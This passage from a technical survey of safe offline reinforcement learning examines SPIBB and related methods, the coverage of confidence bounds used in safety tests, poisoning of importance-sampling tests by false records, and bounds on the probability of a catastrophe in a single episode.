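SPIBB would leave an action's probability in a square unchanged until the data contained that action in that square 33 million times. The largest data set in the experiment had 10,000 trajectories, and Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 20 and 100.

With N∧ = 20, the first term of ζ is about 128. Returns in this grid lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline earns 0.4, so no policy could lose more than 0.4 relative to it. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't rule out any possible loss. The bound would start to be informative at about 2 million visits per state-action pair.

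*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of samples required without changing the algorithm. Much of the requirement comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for an action leading to any state. The proof replaces each jump to one of many states with a chain of yes-or-no steps: first whether the agent lands in state 1, then, if not, whether it lands in state 2, and so on. Each step has two outcomes, so 2^S shrinks to 2², although there are more steps to estimate. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For 100 states, four actions, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the new formula lowers N∧ from about 100 million to 21 million. A second method, based on the beta distribution, lowers it further but still needs over 10 million samples per pair, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in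 practice.

Users therefore usually choose N∧ by experience and calculate ζ afterwards, if at all. δ then has no effect on the policy, so a user who asks for 99.9% confidence gets the same policy as one who asks for 95%, with a slightly larger permitted loss. The increase is small because δ appears only inside a logarithm in the formula for ζ. In the grid example, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the first term by just 7%.

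### How this differs from a safety test

A safety test uses δ to decide whether to return the candidate. SPIBB has no such test and always returns a policy. With very little data, this policy is the baseline, and as the counts grow, it departs from the baseline one state-action pair at a time. SPIBB never reports No Solution Found, but the list of pairs copied from the baseline shows where there was too little data.

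SPIBB also avoids importance weights, which work poorly on long trajectories. If V_max is fixed, the loss it permits grows only in proportion to the horizon 1/(1−γ). But SPIBB needs a finite set of states and a model that describes them correctly, neither of which the safety test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* requires.

The two methods also define "safe" differently. SPIBB counts a policy as a success if it is worse than the baseline by less than ζ, and each further update could lose that much again. It compares the new policy only with the baseline. If the baseline causes hypoglycemia on 30% of days, a new policy that causes it on 29% satisfies the theorem, even if the physician would accept no more than 10%. For this reason, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) calls the baseline's safety a critical assumption.

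### The worst one percent of data sets

Since the theorem guarantees so little at practical values of N∧, the evidence for SPIBB is mainly experimental. In the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets of each size, trained a policy on each with every algorithm, and computed the policy's true expected return. They reported the mean over all data sets and the mean over the worst 1%, which is called the *1% conditional value at risk*, or 1%-CVaR.

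Ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the best policy in the estimated model and relies on that model everywhere, improved on the baseline on average. But its worst 1% of policies did very badly, even with fairly large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained them only once or twice, and a lucky outcome made such an action look excellent. RaMDP, a competing method that subtracts a penalty for rarely seen actions, had one of the two best averages but also produced some catastrophic policies on small data sets. SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline, except with a low N∧ and only ten trajectories.

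The comparison included the t-test version of Thomas and colleagues' high-confidence method. It was nearly safe but improved less. Laroche and colleagues had tuned its δ for the best results and chose 0.9, a nominal confidence of only 10%.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated environments with four actions per state and four possible next states per action. The environments had 50 states according to the main text but 25 according to the appendix. The researchers varied the baseline's quality between random and optimal, and rescaled the results so that the baseline scored 0 and the optimal policy scored 1.

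When the baseline was poor, only a tenth of the way from random to optimal behavior, almost any change helped. Ordinary reinforcement learning and RaMDP had the best means and were also safe, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way up, the relaxed variant of SPIBB had the best mean, and only the SPIBB algorithms avoided bad results in the worst 1%, though some of their scores were still negative. Laroche and colleagues point out that −0.5 is a good performance here, since it is a loss of only about 5% of the distance between random and optimal behavior. They add that the theorem predicts such a loss, but with the N∧ = 10 they used, ζ is above 180, so the theorem would permit any loss.

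These figures describe data randomness. A data set belongs to the worst 1% because the policy trained on it has a low *expected* return, so bad single trajectories under a good policy don't show up in the figures. The 1%-CVaR over data sets doesn't distinguish a policy with steady returns from one with the same expected return whose runs are mostly excellent but occasionally disastrous.

In the grid experiment, only the data set and the policy trained on it change from run to run. In the second experiment, every run also draws a new environment and baseline, so the worst 1% of runs reflects both unlucky data and difficult problems. That 1% doesn't estimate how often a user with one particular environment would receive a bad policy.

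The relaxed variant has no proof of safety, but in most of these tests it was safer than the version that has one.

### Demanding no loss, and softer limits

An earlier method, from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016), permits no loss relative to the baseline. It finds each policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline across all environments that are plausible given the data, then chooses the policy for which this is largest. The baseline's improvement over itself is always zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero. If the true environment is among the plausible ones, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. But finding this policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and Laroche and colleagues report that the safety test in the proposed approximation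 failed consistently in their experiments.

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N∧ = 20, it allows no change to an action's probability after nineteen observations, but any change after twenty. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces this threshold with a limit on the total change in each state, weighted by uncertainty. The method, Soft-SPIBB, multiplies the size of each change in an action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, and keeps the sum below a fixed limit. This allows small changes to the probabilities of rarely seen actions and larger changes for common ones. In the paper's experiments, Soft-SPIBB performed better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst cases.

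Its proof has a gap, because the main theorem assumes that uncertainty can't grow too quickly from one step to the next, and this can fail. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in which a state's only action leads to each of n end states with equal probability. Each end state appears in the data about 1/n as often as the first state, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, two end states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by adding the requirement that the new policy's choices be at least as good as the baseline's in every state of the estimated model. They also found that the bounds of the provably safe algorithms become useful only with huge amounts of data.

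### Unknown baselines and several costs

When a physician doses by judgment, SPIBB has no exact baseline to copy. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate the baseline from the observed frequencies of her actions. If she gave a large dose on 30 of 100 occasions in some state, the estimated baseline does so with probability 0.3. They prove that the guarantee still holds relative to her true policy, but with δ raised to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ covers the error in the estimated baseline, and with an extra term in ζ. If δ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.01, δ + 2δ′ is 0.07. The extra term shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, but in the 25-state grid it would still be about 5 after 10,000 trajectories, again more than any policy could lose. In the experiments, using an estimated baseline reduced performance only slightly.

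In the insulin study, a constraint on low blood sugar let high blood sugar get worse. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) protects several objectives at once. The user chooses how to weigh them in the search, but the guarantee requires that none of them falls more than a set amount below the baseline. Adding objectives requires hardly any more data, because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Satija and colleagues applied the method to a synthetic grid and to records of sepsis treatment in intensive care.

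The algorithm can also enforce an absolute performance floor. It estimates the baseline's true performance, adds the improvement predicted by the model and subtracts the error allowance. It can guarantee any floor below the result, and it returns No Solution Found for a higher one. Setting an absolute floor therefore reintroduces a pass-or-fail test, which isn't needed when the user only wants a comparison with the baseline.

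### Getting more from the same records

If a robot is equally likely to slip anywhere on an icy surface, each step on the ice helps estimate the chance of slipping at every other spot. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) adds together the counts of all state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities. It also removes actions that could not be optimal whatever the probabilities are. In some test problems, these changes reduced the data needed by a factor of about a hundred.

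Pooling has a drawback, because one bad estimate now affects many pairs. In three of the test problems, the worst policies fell below the baseline, and by more than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues stress that all these losses stayed within ζ. But in one of the three, a taxi game whose usual version gives 20 points for delivering a passenger, ζ was about 2,895, so staying within it is a weak guarantee. Their other remedy, raising N∧, is more convincing. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising it from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the losses while preserving the reduction in data needed.

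Counting is impossible when states are camera images or continuous measurements, since no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter, using approximate counts that also included similar states. Training without the baseline made the helicopter fly worse than before. With N∧ of 8 or more, the neural-network version improved on the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs. However, the theorem doesn't cover approximate counts. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that standard methods take the list of states as given, and studies safe improvement with a learned model of the environment instead.

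### When the baseline itself is unsafe

Galesloot and colleagues extend SPIBB with an absolute limit on risk. The user marks which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The algorithm uses the data to compute a range for each transition probability, so that all the true values lie within their ranges with probability at least 90%. It then forbids every action whose risk of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a limit θ under the worst values in these ranges. This filter, called a *shield*, also applies to the baseline, so SPIBB no longer copies the baseline's dangerous actions.

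The researchers tested the shield in four environments, with 1,000 data sets of each size and N∧ between 3 and 7. It helped most when there was little data. In a small version of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded one. That 1% is only ten runs, but the result held at every data size. Sometimes no action met the limit, so the algorithm allowed those that came closest.

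A policy's total risk can exceed the limit θ even if every action passes the shield. The limit applies to each action separately, on the assumption that the policy will act as safely as possible afterwards, and it doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose θ is 20%, as in three of the four environments, and a policy twice takes an action with an immediate risk of just under 20%. The shield allows both actions if a safe choice was available after each, but the chance of reaching an unsafe state is almost 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

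## When is the true error rate higher than δ?

A safety test keeps the error rate at or below δ only if its confidence bound is wrong on at most a fraction δ of data sets. *Coverage* is the fraction of data sets on which a bound is correct. For example, a 95% upper bound on cost should be at or above the true expected cost J on at least 95% of data sets. If coverage is lower than that, the bound has *undercoverage*, and unsafe policies may pass more often than the user allowed.

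A bound's coverage depends on the distribution of the data as well as on the formula. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) say a bound has *guaranteed coverage* only if it reaches the stated confidence at every sample size and for every distribution whose values lie within a known range. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality meet this standard, but most practical safety tests use Student's t-test or the bootstrap, which do not.

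### Why practical tests use approximate bounds

Exact inequalities often need more data than anyone has. The t-test's upper bound on expected cost is usually much tighter:

> U = mean + t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the sample, and t is about 1.66 for n = 100 and δ = 0.05. The bound doesn't depend on the range of the costs, so a huge but unlikely importance weight can't widen it. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples by the central limit theorem. A common rule of thumb counts anything above 30 as large, but Phan and colleagues give an example with log-normal data in which the distribution of the mean is still visibly skewed at 80 samples.

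The bootstrap doesn't assume normality. The version in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), resamples the data with replacement 2,000 times and computes the mean of each sample. It takes a low percentile of these means as the lower bound, after a correction for bias and skew. This works if the data resemble the distribution they came from.

Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, chosen because it has a heavy upper tail, as importance-weighted returns do. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and counted an error if the bound was above 100. Over 100,000 trials, their truncated inequality made no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's stayed near 5% throughout.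 Thomas repeated the simulation in a doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), with a million trials and samples as small as five. BCa's error rate was then above 5%, though still close to it for most sample sizes.

The simulation tested only lower bounds on returns. In that setting, the exact inequality looks wasteful and the t-test looks safe.

### Why the direction of the bound matters

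When a distribution has a heavy upper tail, most small samples contain too few of the rare large values, so their mean and standard deviation s are both too low. The low mean keeps the lower bound safely below the true mean. The occasional sample with too many large values has a mean that is too high, but its s is also large, which lowers the bound and makes the t-test conservative.

Both effects raise the error rate of an upper bound, because the typical sample has a mean that is too low and a margin that is too narrow, which make the bound too low. For 20 values from the same gamma distribution, a standard correction for skewness puts the t-test's error rate at about 2% for the lower bound and about 8% for the upper one. When Phan and colleagues tested upper bounds directly, the t-test's error rate with small samples exceeded 5% for both a right-skewed distribution and a uniform one.

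Costs often have a heavy upper tail because most runs go well and a few go very badly. Defining the return as 1 − C(H) and bounding it from below doesn't help, since the costs' upper tail becomes the returns' lower tail.

The redefinition does help when the danger comes from the importance weights. In the earlier dosing example, the new policy harms the patient on one day in eight. Records that happen to include no harmful days give an average weighted cost of zero, but an average weighted return of only about 0.88. The return falls short because the harmless days account for 87.5% of what the new policy would do, and the rest is missing from the records.

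### A catastrophe that the sample misses

Suppose a candidate policy causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs, and the user accepts at most 0.5%. A simulator supplies 100 runs of the candidate, each with a cost of 1 if there was a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The chance that none of the runs contains a catastrophe is

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In that case every cost is zero, so the mean and standard deviation are zero, the t-test gives U = 0 + 1.66 × 0 / 10 = 0, and the unsafe candidate passes. If the sample contains any catastrophe, the mean is at least 1% and the candidate fails. The true error rate is therefore 37%, about seven times the nominal 5%. The bootstrap does no better, because resampling a hundred zeros gives only zeros.

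A candidate just above the 0.5% limit would pass even more often, on about 61% of data sets. More data lower this rate only slowly. With 598 runs, the t-test also accepts a sample with one catastrophe, so such a candidate would still pass about 20% of the time.

Graded costs make this failure less likely, because near misses raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Chittepu and colleagues use a t-test to put an upper bound on average cost, which is the kind of test that can fail this way. Its margin won't shrink to zero, though, because the cost model's scores vary continuously and the test uses 4,000 held-out data points. Still, a type of response that the language model gives once in 4,000 times will be missing from 37% of such test sets, where it affects neither the mean nor the margin. The verdict could then be wrong if that response's score were extreme enough to move the true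 average past τ.

### Large weights that never turn up

Importance sampling evaluates the new policy on data from the old one, so events that are common under the new policy can be rare in the data. In one of Thomas's experiments, an agent crossed a small grid, and the new policy followed one path on about half of its runs. Under the old policy, that path had a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. It accounted for more than half of the new policy's expected return but never appeared in the 4 million trajectories that the old policy generated, so the ordinary importance-sampling estimate was far too low.

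For a lower bound on return, this error is on the safe side. For an upper bound on weighted costs, it would not be.

*Weighted importance sampling* reduces the influence of large weights by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Its estimates are usually much more accurate, but they are biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels out and leaves that trajectory's return, which estimates the *old* policy's performance. As data accumulate, the estimate moves toward the new policy's performance.

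Thomas found that weighted importance sampling combined with BCa gave the tightest lower bounds of the methods tested. But when the new policy was worse than the old one and there were few trajectories, the error rate was well above 5%. Thomas defends the method in the dissertation by arguing that its bounds seldom exceeded the better policy's performance, so using it would seldom mean accepting a worse policy as an improvement.

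This defense works if the threshold is the baseline's performance or something stricter, but not if the user would accept some loss. Suppose the baseline causes harm on 2% of days, the user allows 5%, and the candidate causes harm on 10%. The candidate could easily pass if its estimate starts near 2%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* avoids the problem by using the weighted version only to rank candidates and the ordinary version for the safety test.

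### Errors that grow with the data

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If the records give the wrong probabilities for the baseline's actions, or if the environment has changed since the records were collected, the estimate converges to the wrong value while the margin keeps shrinking.

Suppose the true rate of harm is about 10%, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 per run, and the estimate is too low by one percentage point on average. With 100 runs, the margin is about five points, much larger than the bias, so a 95% upper bound fails about 9% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the margin is half a point, and the bound fails about 95% of the time.

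*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation of treatment effects. As the sample grew, the ordinary bootstrap interval became narrower and less valid. In the proposed alternative, the user states how far outcomes might have shifted between the old setting and the new one, and the interval is widened to match. In four simulated settings, its coverage was near the nominal level with a moderate allowance for shift and reached 100% with a larger one. The method therefore depends on the user's guess about the size of the shift.

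Biased estimates cause the same problem when people have to estimate the baseline's probabilities from its behavior. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) tested bootstrap intervals in this setting for single-step decisions. Coverage was worse where the estimates were less accurate, which the paper attributes to bias in the intervals. The paper's new estimator was more accurate, but some of that gain came with lower coverage.

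Estimated weights don't always lead to undercoverage. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) examined 90% intervals for single outcomes instead of averages. With estimated weights, the intervals still reached 90% coverage and were slightly more conservative than with the true weights. Ignoring the difference between the policies was much worse than estimating the weights, and coverage fell further the more the policies differed.

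### One corrupted record

A safety test also assumes that the records are genuine. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked how many false trajectories it takes to make a test accept a policy worse than the baseline. They studied an attacker who adds copies of the most misleading trajectory possible, one with the largest importance weight and a perfect return. This attack is the worst case, but faulty sensors or badly transcribed medical notes can also produce false records.

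The experiments used 1,500 genuine trajectories, a small gridworld and an insulin simulator. The test failed after 49 false trajectories in both environments with ordinary importance sampling, and after only one with weighted importance sampling.

The number 49 follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If i is the largest possible weight and N the total number of trajectories, the margin is i × √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ). Adding k false trajectories raises the mean by about i × k / N. The weight i appears in both expressions and cancels, so the attack succeeds once

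> k > √( N × ln(1/δ) / 2 ) ≈ 48.2

for δ = 0.05 and N = 1,549. Ozisik and Thomas point out that one morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump could supply 49 bad records. In the weighted version, a single trajectory with an enormous weight makes up nearly all of the total weight, so the estimate jumps to that trajectory's return. Hoeffding's inequality is already exact, so a better inequality would not have prevented the failure with ordinary importance sampling.

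An algorithm named Panacea limits the effect of corrupt records by capping the importance weights. The user states how many records may be corrupt and how much distortion is tolerable, and the algorithm computes the cap from these numbers. In the insulin simulation, with a strict setting, it took 65 false trajectories to break the weighted test instead of one. But the user has to guess the number of corrupt records, and a low cap also reduces genuine large weights, so the system keeps the baseline more often.

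### Is the defense of quasi-Seldonian methods convincing?

Thomas and colleagues argue in the supplement to their 2019 paper that some problems offer too little data for any exact method to return a policy, so a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, which uses approximate bounds, may be the only practical choice. They also note that scientists routinely use t-tests and bootstraps, even in high-risk medical research. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues wrote that assuming normality may be a minor error compared with assuming that the environment doesn't change.

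The first argument is sound, as the figures for exact bounds below show. The medical precedent is weaker because it offers little reassurance about an event that the sample is likely to miss altogether. The approximation works well when the outcome of interest occurs many times in the sample. If a policy exactly at the safety limit would produce about 30 harmful runs in the sample, the t-test's error rate is around 8%, which many users could accept. The argument about changing environments doesn't help either, because the two errors can add up.

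The researchers also measured low error rates. Besides the insulin study, they tested classifiers that predicted whether Brazilian students would earn a grade average above 3.0. The constraints were five definitions of fairness between men and women, and the tests used δ = 0.05 and 250 trials. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions.

But a low rate of unsafe results doesn't show that the bound has good coverage. A bound that is too low doesn't cause an unsafe result if the candidate is safe anyway or the bound still exceeds τ. Testing coverage requires comparing the bound with the true value, whether or not the candidate passes.

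*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) checked 12,960 nominal 95% bootstrap intervals against known true values, for policies that choose which k candidates receive a limited resource. Intervals from the *direct method*, which predicts outcomes with a fitted model, contained the true value only 89% of the time. The bootstrap treated the fitted model as fixed and so ignored the uncertainty in fitting it. Intervals from weighted importance sampling contained the true value more than 95% of the time but were wider, with a median width of 20% of the policy's value, compared with 12% for the direct method. According to the paper, these figures describe its own benchmark and not coverage in general.

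Measuring a method's coverage reliably takes many repetitions. *PERRY* (2025), which adds auxiliary data to off-policy evaluation, measures the coverage of its 95% intervals over 50 repetitions. With that many repetitions, a method whose true coverage is 90% would still show coverage of 96% or more about one time in nine.

Thomas and colleagues attach conditions to their defense. Because users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, they ask researchers to state them clearly. They also say that nobody should relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by restricting it to problems where its assumptions hold, if real problems will not meet them. Chittepu and colleagues, who include Thomas, come close to doing this. Their main theorem guarantees an error rate of at most δ if the cost estimates are normally distributed, but their abstract mentions the proof without this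 assumption. The paper states the assumption plainly and describes an exact alternative, so a careful reader won't be misled.

The defense is convincing for graded costs, moderate weights and harms that occur many times in the data. It fails for rare catastrophes, which are often the main reason people want a guarantee.

### What exact bounds cost

The table below gives 95% upper bounds for 100 runs without a catastrophe, and the number of such runs each method needs to certify a rate of 0.5%.

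| Method | Upper bound after 100 clean runs | Clean runs needed to certify 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 0% | 2 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 3.0% | 598 |
| Betting, at half the maximum stake | 5.7% | 1,194 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.7% | 1,723 |
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | 59,915 |

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to costs of 0 or 1. It is the highest rate of harm at which a sample at least this good would still occur 5% of the time. After n runs without harm, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

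Phan and colleagues extended this kind of precision to graded costs with a known maximum. Their method starts from the fact that if you knew the true distribution, you could replace each cost by the probability of a cost no higher than it, and these probabilities would behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. (This holds exactly for continuous distributions.) The method works as follows:

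1. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them, and treat them as the probabilities that belong to the sorted costs.
2. Find the highest mean that fits these probabilities, by moving the probability between two neighboring costs to the higher one. Any probability above the largest observed cost goes to the maximum possible cost.
3. Do the same for every sample that ranks no higher than the real one on some chosen statistic, such as the average squared cost, and keep the highest mean.
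4. Repeat with new random numbers, for example 10,000 times, and take the 95th percentile of the results as the upper bound.

With a suitable statistic, the bound is never looser than Anderson's, and at the usual confidence levels it is never looser than Hoeffding's either. For costs of 0 or 1, ranking samples by their mean gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound. Computing the bound takes a few seconds for 50 samples.

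Phan and colleagues also mention a confidence interval that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed independently at about the same time, which improves on Hoeffding's inequality. It uses a series of bets. To test whether the expected cost could be as high as m, imagine a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets before each run that its cost will be below m. The capital is multiplied by

> 1 + λ × (m − C)

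after a run with cost C, where λ is the stake. If the true mean is m or higher, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ = 20 dollars is at most 5%. A bettor who does reach 20 dollars therefore has good evidence that the mean is below m. The upper bound is the lowest m that the bets rule out, and it stays valid even if the user checks it after every run.

At the maximum stake, the bettor would need 598 clean runs to rule out a rate of 0.5%, the same number as with Clopper–Pearson, but would lose all the money after a single catastrophe. With smaller stakes, the bettor would need more runs but would have money left to keep betting after a catastrophe. Betting methods used in practice adjust the stake based on earlier runs.

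Even the best exact bound will often reject good policies. Suppose a candidate causes a catastrophe in only 0.1% of runs, a fifth of the permitted rate. With 598 runs, the Clopper–Pearson test accepts it only if no catastrophe occurs, which happens with probability 0.999⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 55%. The algorithm would return No Solution Found on the other 45% of data sets.

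## How likely is a catastrophe in a single episode?

A patient starting a new dosing policy will probably want to know what could happen tomorrow, but the two-level guarantee covers only the average over all the days the policy could produce. That average still implies a limit on the chance of a catastrophe in a single episode. Deriving this limit takes one step for the randomness in trajectories and another for the randomness in the data.

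### From an average to one episode

Take a safe policy first, so that J ≤ τ, and suppose that costs are never negative. Call a run catastrophic if its cost is at least c. Catastrophic runs contribute at least c × Pr(C(H) ≥ c) to the expected cost, and the other runs can't bring it down. Dividing by c gives Markov's inequality:

> Pr( C(H) ≥ c | safe policy ) ≤ τ / c

If the expected cost per day is at most τ = 0.5 and a coma costs at least c = 50, a coma happens on at most τ/c = 1% of days. If the cost is instead 1 when a coma happens and 0 otherwise, c is 1 and the limit is τ itself.

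Many constraints in safe reinforcement learning give later steps less weight. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a popular form, in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and the user limits the expected discounted sum. Markov's inequality still applies, but c must be the discounted cost of the catastrophe. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a catastrophe at step 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 to the sum, so its probability could be as high as about 7.5 times τ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that when the only cost is a single 1 for entering an unsafe state, the discounted limit is exactly a limit on the probability of entering that state during a run that has a 1−γ chance of stopping after each step.

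The second step brings in the data. On at most a fraction δ of data sets, the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad that policy is, so we have to assume that it causes a catastrophe every time. By the law of total probability,

> Pr(catastrophe in the next episode) ≤ δ × 1 + (1 − δ) × τ/c

where the probability on the left covers both the data and the trajectory.

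Suppose δ = 0.05 and the algorithm has certified a catastrophe probability of 0.001. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, and 98% of it comes from δ. If the algorithm had certified one in a million instead, the total would still be just over 0.05.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the observation that nobody can be certain that a safety claim is true. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use a sum of the same form for a component that recognizes stop signs. They want it to miss a sign with probability at most 0.002, and they treat any use outside the intended conditions, such as after the car crosses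 from Germany into France, as a certain failure. If 0.05% of uses fall outside those conditions, about 0.0015 of the 0.002 remains for errors within them.

They also ask for 99.99% confidence in the test results. If the full 0.002 is available for ordinary errors, the test allows fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images. Counting the remaining 0.01% as certain failure would raise the total only from 0.002 to 0.0021, because δ is much smaller than τ here.

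### When the bound is exact and when it fails

The combined bound is exact if the algorithm returns an unsafe policy on exactly a fraction δ of data sets, its unsafe policies cause a catastrophe in every run, and its safe policies cause one with probability exactly τ/c and have zero cost in all other runs. This is possible in theory, but a policy that causes a catastrophe in every run would almost never pass a test.

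Negative costs break the first step. Suppose the cost of a day is its harm minus its benefit, and it comes to +1 on half of the days and −1 on the other half. The expected cost is zero, which satisfies τ = 0, yet every second day is bad. If costs can't go below −b, adding b to every cost repairs the inequality:

> Pr( C(H) ≥ c ) ≤ (τ + b) / (c + b)

In the example, this gives 1/2, which is correct. Without a lower limit on costs, there is no bound. The learned costs that Chittepu and colleagues use for language models can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average.

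*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a limit on expected cost into a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe region. Let η be the permitted probability and T + 1 the number of steps. Each unsafe step costs 1 − η/(T+1) and each safe step costs −η/(T+1), so every run's total cost is its number of unsafe steps minus η. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most η. By Markov's inequality, the probability of having any unsafe steps is then also at most η. A policy can still meet the probability limit while breaking the cost limit, if it leaves the region very rarely but then stays outside for many steps.

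A constraint relative to a baseline fails in a different way, because its threshold can be unknown. In the insulin study by Thomas and colleagues, τ is the baseline's expected cost, so the bound gives no number until someone estimates that cost.

With graded costs, a new policy can be safe by this standard and still introduce a harm that the baseline never caused. Suppose the baseline has a cost of 1 on 20% of days, the new policy has a cost of 10 on 1.5% of days, and the cost is otherwise zero. The expected cost falls from 0.2 to 0.15. By Markov's inequality, keeping the expected cost at or below 0.2 guarantees only that a cost of 10 or more occurs on at most 2% of days.

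When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the baseline stays in use, with its own probability p_b of causing a catastrophe. If p_b is greater than τ/c, it has to replace τ/c in the combined bound.

### Passing the test and then failing

The combined bound makes no use of how the algorithm tests its candidate. Suppose the candidate runs n times, for example in a simulator, and the algorithm returns it only if none of the runs is catastrophic. If each run is catastrophic with probability p, then

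> Pr( the candidate passes, then fails in the next episode ) = p(1 − p)ⁿ

A dangerous candidate seldom passes, and a candidate that usually passes is seldom dangerous. With n = 100:

| True probability p | Chance of passing | Chance of passing and then failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.37% |
| 3% | 4.8% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst case, p = 1/(n+1), where the product is just under 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. For n = 100 the maximum is 0.0037. The combined bound for the same test is about 21 times as high. One hundred clean runs certify a rate of at most about 3% with 95% confidence, so the combined bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0295 ≈ 0.078.

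You can use the smaller figure without knowing p. It also holds if p varies with the training data, because an average of such products can't exceed their maximum. But it holds only if the search for the candidate didn't use the test runs and the next episode takes place under the same conditions as the test.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) applies this argument to software faults. The probability that a given fault survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next run is below 1/(eT). Summing over faults, a program that starts with N of them fails on the next run with probability below N/(eT), provided that engineers correctly remove every fault the tests reveal. The same sum applies to an algorithm that tests ℓ candidates in turn, each on n fresh runs, and returns the first one to pass. With 27 candidates and n = 100, the probability that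 the algorithm returns a candidate that fails on its next run is below 27/(100e), or about 10%.

Bishop also calculates that if a piece of code runs r times as often in use as in testing, the bound for a fault in that code grows by a factor of r. In one of his examples, a program has three segments of equal length, and one branch ran 1% of the time in testing. When that branch ran half of the time in real use, the average bound for the program rose 17-fold.

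Importance weights have the same effect when the test uses the baseline's records. In the earlier dosing example, harm occurred only on days with a weight of 125, so the limit becomes 125/(en), or 4.6% after 1,000 days. The example reaches this limit because a 37% chance of a clean record times a 12.5% risk of harm is also 4.6%.

If the candidate fails its test, the patient stays on the baseline, which has a catastrophe risk of p_b. Averaged over passing and failing, the chance of a catastrophe in the next episode is at most p_b + 1/(en), which is 2.4% when p_b = 2% and n = 100. The exact maximum for these values is lower, at 2.05%, because a candidate adds risk only if it is worse than the baseline, and one with a 3% risk passes only about 5% of the time.

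### A thousand episodes under one policy

Suppose now that τ = 0.0001, still with δ = 0.05. The combined bound for one episode is 0.0501. Someone might treat 1,000 episodes as 1,000 independent risks of this size, and conclude that a catastrophe is practically certain. That would charge δ a thousand times, although the algorithm drew its data only once. If the draw was unlucky, the policy is unsafe in all 1,000 episodes, and otherwise it is safe in all of them. The correct bound for m episodes charges δ once:

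> Pr(at least one catastrophe) ≤ δ + (1 − δ) × ( 1 − (1 − τ)^m )

For m = 1,000 this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.095 ≈ 0.14. The formula treats the episodes as independent once the policy is fixed. Without that assumption, the last bracket becomes mτ and the result is 0.145.

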